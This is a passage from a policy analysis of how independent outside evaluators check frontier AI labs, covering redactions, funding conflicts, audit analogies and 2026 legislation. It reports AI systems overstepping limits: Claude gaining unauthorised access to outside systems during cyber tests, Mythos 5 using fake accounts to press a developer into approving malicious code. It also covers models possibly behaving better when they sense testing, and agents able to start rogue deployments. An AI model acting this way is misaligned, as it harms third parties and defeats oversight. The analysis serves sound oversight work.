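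Employees must also feel safe enough to talk. Within a month of Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, the three deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that Korbak followed existing policies while OpenAI was still drawing up rules for an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni was negotiating with other companies over keeping models' reasoning readable and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

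They also deny leaking information to the press. They say that Wang still had access to an executive's inbox because the company had failed to revoke it, opened a sensitive email there by accident, and reported it within minutes. The letter gives only their side, so outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) takes the dismissals as proof that labs can't be left to police themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this reading is partisan too.

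The dismissals could harm outside evaluation even if they were fully justified. A researcher who has watched METR's main contact lose his job will probably hesitate to tell METR anything that a manager has not cleared. Korbak and colleagues report that former coworkers had become afraid, and they feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to cut auditors' access. OpenAI did not end that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. The list of approved staff does that, and employees on it know that they are allowed to talk to those organisations, but it also means that OpenAI chooses who speaks to them.

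### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's 2026 reviews show how publication changed as its access grew. In February and March, it studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report points out.

In October, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove anything from it. It did neither, and METR made only small changes after Anthropic's comments, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

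METR's next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, went much deeper, but Anthropic also removed far more from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and analysed internal data on computing, staffing and test results. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

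Anthropic had less formal power over this study than over the October review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. Anthropic had not used its broader redaction right in the October review, which contained little it wanted to keep secret. It redacted much more under the narrower right, once METR had seen its research data. An evaluator with more access has more to report, but the lab also has more to redact, so the wording of a redaction right is a poor guide to how much the public will see.

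METR still criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed one of its own early warning thresholds. An evaluator that had lost its independence would probably have left that out. But the redactions made it harder for everyone else to check METR's reasoning. The bank's risk department can read METR's estimate and see that some of the support for it is missing, but it can't tell whether the missing material would make the estimate look stronger or weaker to another expert. It therefore has to trust METR in much the way it would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic.

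Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that the information was commercially very sensitive and could help other AI developers progress faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

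The reason is plausible, because details of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help a less careful rival do the same, which would worry people who care about safety as much as Anthropic's shareholders. But an embarrassing fact can also be commercially sensitive, and Anthropic alone makes the decision. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. That clause helps only if somebody who has seen the redacted text can say whether OpenAI complied. Apollo will have seen the text, and may explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

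### Fees, customers and friends

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

Auditors' independence is usually tested by the share of their revenue that comes from a single client, and Accenture appears to pass. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue over those five years, far below the 10% or 15% that other professions often allow. METR or Transluce would fail the same test if either accepted a tenth of that $1 billion.

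The test doesn't cover Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large businesses adopt Claude. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, and Anthropic (2025) called these staff one of the largest groups of Claude practitioners in the world. They also planned to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of Accenture developers. In the joint announcement, Anthropic called this its largest deployment of the product, TechInformed reported.

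A damaging report by Faculty could therefore cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee, because its consultants would have to explain the report to clients they had advised to buy Claude. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include holding no shares in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not be dependent in a strict sense, because it could replace Claude with another lab's model, but switching would be expensive. However, Accenture also has a reputation to protect in many industries, and it knows how businesses use AI, which a small research group may not.

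METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study, but it did use free tokens (the units in which labs charge for their models), mostly to analyse data. Gyges argues that METR is still not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company and has too few people, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

For the first point, Gyges relies on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks the same rule would exclude METR from assessing Anthropic. The comparison is fair, but few people outside the labs understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and they tend to know one another. Balesni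 helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Applying a strict rule now might exclude most of the qualified evaluators. OpenAI has chosen milder protocols, which cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

Staffing is a practical problem. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, and they were studying a company with thousands of employees. METR now has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR staff have argued in the past that labs' reluctance to share information limits outside scrutiny more than METR's size does, but that is harder to defend now that a lab has given METR this much access.

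Gyges wrote in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Those terms answer part of the third objection, because Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Boero (2026) makes this point in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can still decide not to continue the arrangement, whereas a bank can't ask the supervisors Amodei mentioned to leave if it dislikes their conclusions, since their powers come from banking law. METR itself has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the labs.

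Donors can create a conflict too. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest private donors to AI safety research, were early investors in Anthropic. A nonprofit can refuse a lab's money and still depend on people who grow richer when the lab does well. This tie is weaker than a fee from the lab, because a donor doesn't negotiate the evaluator's access or read the draft report. How far it applies to METR or Transluce depends on who funds them. Readers could judge that if they had a list of each evaluator's donors and those donors' holdings in AI companies.

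### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not another, so a single verdict on each agreement would leave out most of what matters.

| Evaluator | Ownership | Funding | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Strong: a nonprofit | Fairly strong: no fee, but close social ties | The best of the six, though Anthropic can end it | Free to criticise, with much of the evidence missing |
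| Faculty at Anthropic | Fairly strong: part of a large separate company | Weak: a fee and a much larger partnership | Good on paper | Too early to judge |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Fairly strong: a separate company | Unclear | Weak if Meinke is right | Fairly strong: it can explain what it could not see |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mixed: Anthropic is an investor | Unclear | Deep, but mainly for OpenAI's benefit | Weak: the public is a secondary audience |
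| METR at OpenAI | Strong: a nonprofit | Unclear | Deep within one training run | Untested |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Strong: a nonprofit | Fairly strong: no fee | Narrow, but it will publish refusals | Weak on internal-only models |

Ownership is the smallest threat to the five evaluators' independence, since no lab owns any of them. A regulator that checked only for mergers would find nothing wrong with these arrangements. According to a report Mowshowitz relates, OpenAI did consider buying Goodfire, which turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good if it didn't sell.

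Anthropic pays Accenture, but whether a lab pays an evaluator doesn't predict how much the evaluator will tell the public. Transluce takes no fee, yet it can't publish anything about internal-only models. METR takes no fee from Anthropic and could publish its conclusions, but without most of the best evidence. If Accenture's money came from a common fund, Anthropic could still decide what Faculty saw.

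Access is the hardest to secure, partly because of timing. Transluce's six weeks will end in January 2027 and Apollo's four months around March. Both will be writing their reports while OpenAI decides whether to invite them back and how much to show them next time.

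## What does oversight lose if labs own or control the checks?

An evaluator that wants to be invited back might soften a finding, and a lab that owned the evaluator could withhold it. The harm to people who rely on the report would depend on how informative a clean report was to begin with.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that labs release 1,000 models and 100 of them have a serious fault. A check catches 80 of the faulty models and never flags a sound one. The 900 sound models and the 20 faulty ones it misses all get clean reports. A buyer who insists on a clean report therefore cuts the risk of a serious fault from 10% to 2.2% (20 in 920), a reduction of more than three-quarters.

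If the check's owner withholds half of what the check finds and releases those 40 models with clean reports too, 60 of the 960 models with clean reports are faulty. The risk is then 6.3%, nearly three times as high. A lab can do the same damage without hiding any findings, by restricting an outside evaluator's access so much that the evaluator finds only 40 of the 100 faults and 60 faulty models again get clean reports.

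These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. They also hold only if the lab leaves the withheld faults in place. If it quietly repaired those 40 models before release, the risk after a clean report would be 2.1%, and secrecy would have done buyers almost no harm. The danger comes from faults a lab knows about but can't fix before launch, which are probably also the ones it would least like to publish.

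A buyer can't see whether a lab is withholding findings, so the buyer has to guess. If the bank thinks a lab is equally likely to publish everything or to withhold half, it should estimate the risk after a clean report at 4.3%. That is too low for a lab that withholds findings and about twice the true figure for one that publishes everything. An honest lab therefore has a commercial reason to want a check it doesn't control, because without one it can't prove that its clean reports are more reliable than a rival's.

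### When companies choose and pay their auditors

It is usually hard to tell whether an auditor has distorted a report, because nobody else has measured the same thing. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent a second team to repeat auditors' measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends its report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000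 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 factories that owed such an audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random and changed the audit system for those factories in four ways, while the other 240 stayed under the old system for the two years of the study. They assigned each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. They had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, so the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter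 earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system. There, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems.

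Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. This comparison leaves out factories that were also in a separate trial of more frequent inspections.

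Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depended on one another: without the repeat measurements, a factory could still have bribed a better-paid auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor could still have won business by being known as lenient.

Labs choose their evaluators, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and they can decline to renew an agreement. Gujarat's old audit system had strict rules that failed, which is a good reason to doubt that a code of conduct can remove the resulting pressure on evaluators. But an evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR at Anthropic, lacks one of the motives the Gujarat auditors had. Evaluators also put their names to public reports, which other researchers read closely.

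Measurements of AI risk would also be harder to repeat than those of factory smoke, which can be sampled again with the same instruments and compared with a legal limit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that labs' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same records, which makes a lenient one hard to catch. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. More honest reports about AI might change much less if nobody with similar authority acts on them.

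### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the borrowers. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the effects. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. Within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the staff who issued new ratings and dealt with clients. The difference between the two groups' judgements predicted later downgrades.

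The second result is more worrying for AI, because it suggests that an organisation can hold a more accurate view internally than the one it sells. A lab that bought an evaluator might keep all its experts and still publish weaker conclusions than they would have reached alone. Investors can eventually discover that a rating agency was lenient, because borrowers either repay or default. Buyers of AI may not have that check, since a model with a rare but catastrophic fault might run for years without showing it.

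Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel to a lab's own safety team. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings set it off before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

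The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

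Boeing's check found the problem, but the company didn't report it outside. A lab's employees have even less reason to pass on such a result, because most of them aren't authorized to act for a regulator. But the FAA had good reason to delegate the work, since Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than the agency's staff did, and air travel in the United States had become extremely safe while the FAA relied on manufacturers in this way. The case is stronger evidence that a regulator needs its own access to test results than that companies shouldn't test their own products.

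### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and how many likes, comments and shares they received. Newsrooms used it to find popular stories. Facebook bought the company in 2016 and soon made the tool free. For several years, the purchase gave more people a better tool, and researchers and journalists came to rely on it to trace false claims about elections and COVID-19.

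In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, began using CrowdTangle to publish daily lists of the American link posts with the most activity on Facebook. Right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected, correctly, that likes and comments don't show how many people see a post. In April 2021 the company broke up the CrowdTangle team, and the founder, Brandon Silverman, left later that year.

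That August, Facebook published its own report on the most widely viewed posts. The New York Times then revealed that Facebook had prepared an earlier edition and shelved it over fears that it would look bad. The most viewed link in that edition was a news story about a doctor who had died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook released the edition the day after the Times story. Readers of the August report learned of the earlier edition only because somebody told a newspaper.

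Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in early 2022 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was open to academic and non-profit researchers who applied through a university consortium. Most commercial newsrooms didn't qualify. Researchers also lost dashboards they could share with the public and a quick way to follow a rumour as it spread.

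Meta says the library is better. It includes comments and view counts for posts, which CrowdTangle did not, and Meta said CrowdTangle had given an incomplete picture of the platform. The library probably was an improvement for a university team with approval and several months to spend, but local reporters lost access, and Meta gained more say over who could see the data.

CrowdTangle depended on Facebook's data even before the sale, so Facebook might have cut it off if CrowdTangle's founders had refused to sell. It is therefore hard to say how much of the loss the purchase caused. The parallel with AI is closest for monitoring tools that rely on a lab's records, and weaker for Promptfoo, whose users have the code. But CrowdTangle's trouble, like the narrowing of Stackdriver, came only years after the sale.

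### What METR's reviews added

Outside reviews of labs' risk reports give some idea of what would be lost if the labs did all the checking. METR's first such review covered a 2025 Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it began with drafts. METR followed up on Anthropic's arguments and asked for more evidence, and as a result both the report and the review went through several revisions.

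In early 2026, METR examined two documents about Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with the conclusion of one, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by sabotaging the people and systems around it, but considered several steps in the argument weak. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

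The other document argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, which METR criticised in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One person, or 6% of the sample, had left a question blank, and Anthropic's summary counted the blank as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

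METR reached a similar result in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

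METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict each time, but it added more than that agreement suggests, because the reasons for a verdict determine how long it lasts. Risk kept low by good safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, each improvement in their abilities makes the verdict less reassuring.

In November METR disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR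 calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the figure was to two.

METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

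Outside scrutiny can also uncover problems before the outsider reports anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found more transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and that those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident anyway, but it had already published its count of three.

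### One set of questions for four rivals

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR put the same questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside each company could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies shared their models, the models' raw reasoning and private information about how they used and monitored their AI.

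METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments very hard to stop. It expected doing so to become considerably easier within months. No single lab could have written this report, because its rivals would not have shown it their internal models. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's safety work mostly from what each publishes.

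The companies could not veto the report. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some evaluations for approval. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. A company could therefore withhold a bad result entirely. If a fifth company had joined and left after a worrying finding, the report would still have named only the four that stayed.

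METR also made compromises to preserve its relationships with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it thought they were important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The bank can therefore learn something about the industry from the report, but gets little help choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the compromises, since most readers would not have noticed them.

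### What labs do better themselves

A lab's own staff can search far more material than any outsider has so far. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and Anthropic found no other case of similar or greater severity. METR, which had two and a half people on its autumn study, could not have done this without Anthropic's data, computers and engineers.

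A lab can also act on what it finds without waiting for a report. When a model is doing damage, it is usually most useful for someone who can switch it off to discover the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to training and security the company had made by 31 August, a month after it disclosed the first incidents. At that point it was still planning METR's independent review.

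Labs do disclose some of what they find. Anthropic published all four incidents. Its August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of one kind of chemical and biological risk, though not above "low". The gap supports both sides of the argument, because Anthropic reported it voluntarily but its staff had taken most of a year to notice it.

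In the calculation with 1,000 models, a lab's greater access makes up for only a modest amount of withholding. If the lab's own team finds 95 of the 100 faults, it can withhold up to 16% of them and still leave buyers no worse off than an outside check that finds 80 and publishes them all. If it withholds half, the chance that a model with a clean report is faulty rises to 5.5%, compared with 2.2% for the outside check.

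Many small businesses would have no check without a bundled one, just as many home users would have no antivirus software if it weren't built in. Even if the lab hides half of what its check finds, a 6.3% risk is better than the 10% risk with no check. People who object to bundled safety tools have to take these customers into account, because there are many of them.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes, some of them serious. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the partner's test environment was misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic has an interest in pointing this out, and its own model still carried out the intrusions, but an evaluator's error made them possible.

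The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a worse experience with Claude Mythos 5, and in that case AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI itself made the incident public and has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

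Anthropic and AISI then studied the model's behaviour separately. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either training has improved or the models more often realise they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, a clean report is less reassuring than it seems, whoever writes it. Independence alone can't settle the question, but if only Anthropic had studied the models, readers might not have known that the explanation was in doubt.

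Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. An in-house team under that pressure might report every fault it finds and still not have the time or staff to look for enough of them.

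The two kinds of check work best together. Suppose a lab's team and an outside evaluator each catch 80 of the 100 faulty models, and the lab withholds half of its findings while the evaluator publishes everything. If the evaluator is as likely to catch a fault the lab missed as one the lab found, 12 faulty models get clean reports from both, and a model with two clean reports has a 1.3% chance of being faulty. If both miss exactly the same faults, that chance is 2.2%. The real figure is probably between these, since labs and evaluators often use similar methods. Both are much lower than the 6.3% risk buyers face when they have only the lab's report.

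### Who relies on the check

The deploying firm usually has the most ways to protect itself. The bank can test its own customer-service agent before launch, watch it afterwards and stop using it if something goes wrong. If a lab buys the bank's testing tool, the bank can compare its results with another tool's. The bank is more exposed to faults that appear only in rare circumstances, or that came from the model's training, because it can't look for those itself. It would also lose a fair way to compare suppliers if each lab published only its own tests, with questions it chose, because the bank could not tell whether a better score meant a safer model.

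A regulator has to decide which companies need its attention. If it can't trust the reports it gets, it may stop using them, as happened in Gujarat, where the regulator's review of audits had become mostly a formality. A regulator that read only Anthropic's public August report would have learned that the speed-up was less than twofold, and might have concluded that it had more time than METR thought. Unlike a bank, a regulator can sometimes demand the evidence by law, but it first has to know that the evidence exists.

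Suppose a serious fault would cost the bank $10 million. To insure against it, an insurer would need to charge about $217,000 if the lab publishes everything and $625,000 if it withholds half, before adding expenses and profit. An insurer that can't tell which kind of lab it is might charge about $426,000 for both. Customers of the lab that withholds half would then pay roughly $200,000 too little, while customers of the honest lab would pay about that much too much, and some of them might go without cover.

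Unlike the bank, the insurer could face 100 claims at once from one hidden fault if it covers 100 businesses that all use the same model. Withholding raises the chance of this from 2.2% to 6.3%, and the insurer can't reduce it by signing up more customers of the same lab. It would have to keep much more money in reserve or refuse to cover this kind of loss.

The public has the least protection. Most people who could be harmed by a frontier model never chose it, can't cancel a contract with the lab and won't read a risk report. They depend on journalists, academics and campaigners to read the evidence for them, the same groups that lost most when CrowdTangle closed. The public also faces risks from models that labs use only internally. Customers can't test those models, and their insurers have no reason to price the risks. The developer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick was neither testing nor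 buying the model, and had no way of knowing that an AI was behind the accounts.

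## Which rules and funding arrangements could keep the checks independent?

A lab can weaken an outside check by controlling the evaluator's access, payment or publications, or by owning the evaluator, and most remedies deal with only one of these. For example, a fund that pays evaluators gives them no right of access to a lab. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules for outside evaluation, but in December 2026 labs still chose nearly all of their evaluators.

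### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these risks, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

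A signatory still picks its evaluator, so the criteria for independence matter a lot. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, its AI Office proposed a scoring system in July 2026, not yet final, that covers evaluators' qualifications and their freedom from the lab's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission also has a stronger power. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company that refuses access.

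California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026). The law also protects whistleblowers who report to public authorities and certain colleagues, and the California Governor's Office (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its benefits. It may not cover an engineer who tells an outside evaluator such as METR about a broken monitor.

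In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A designated organisation may charge the lab market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. The second, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

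New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and doesn't require an outside audit either. Illinois's legislature went further in May 2026 with SB 315, which would make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor all reasonably necessary material. According to the California committee's analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Illinois's governor had signalled he would sign it.

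The same analysis describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one of them twice a year and show it unredacted records.

| Rule | Status | Must a lab use an outside evaluator? | Who picks the evaluator? |
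|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Usually, if it has signed | The lab |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | The lab |
| California SB 813 | Signed, criteria due by 2028 | No | The lab |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | The lab |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 | Yes, every year | The lab |
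| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, twice a year | The lab, from a licensed list |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes | The lab |

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

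Amodei wants binding rules. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a law, Anthropic could no longer end outside evaluation, but it could still replace METR with a more lenient evaluator unless the law also restricted its choice.

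### A right to look inside

A legal duty to admit evaluators would give Apollo something to enforce in its dispute with OpenAI over access. But wording like the Illinois bill's "reasonably necessary" is open to interpretation. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes a clearer test, under which evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. A lab could hardly call a log irrelevant if its own safety team relies on it. But a lab could comply by giving its own team less access. Microsoft's 2009 promise of equal access to Windows used the same principle and had the same gap.

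Evaluators would also need quick decisions on their requests. Transluce can't appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation, and a court ruling would come too late for its six-week assessment. A regulator that could rule within days would be more useful, though it would need technical staff who understood the requests.

Outside monitoring firms need a different kind of access. A duty of interoperability would oblige a lab that runs customers' agents to give outside monitors the same records and the same ability to stop an action as its own monitor. Europe's Digital Markets Act already imposes a similar duty on Microsoft for Windows, and the EU's Data Act helps customers move their data between cloud services. The lab would have to document its interfaces and change them more slowly, and every interface gives attackers another way in. Equal access also wouldn't make customers pay for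 an outside product, as makers of home antivirus software found.

Researchers who test public models without an agreement with the lab risk losing their accounts or being sued if they report a fault, because labs' terms often forbid attempts to get around their safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that labs promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, or suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, added proposals for standard forms for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

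Europe's Code of Practice contains a version of this protection. Signatories promise outside evaluators free access to models on the market and agree not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. The burden on a lab is small, although its staff have to distinguish researchers from people who only claim to be researchers. These commitments don't help anyone who wants to examine an unreleased model.

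### Who pays, and who assigns the work

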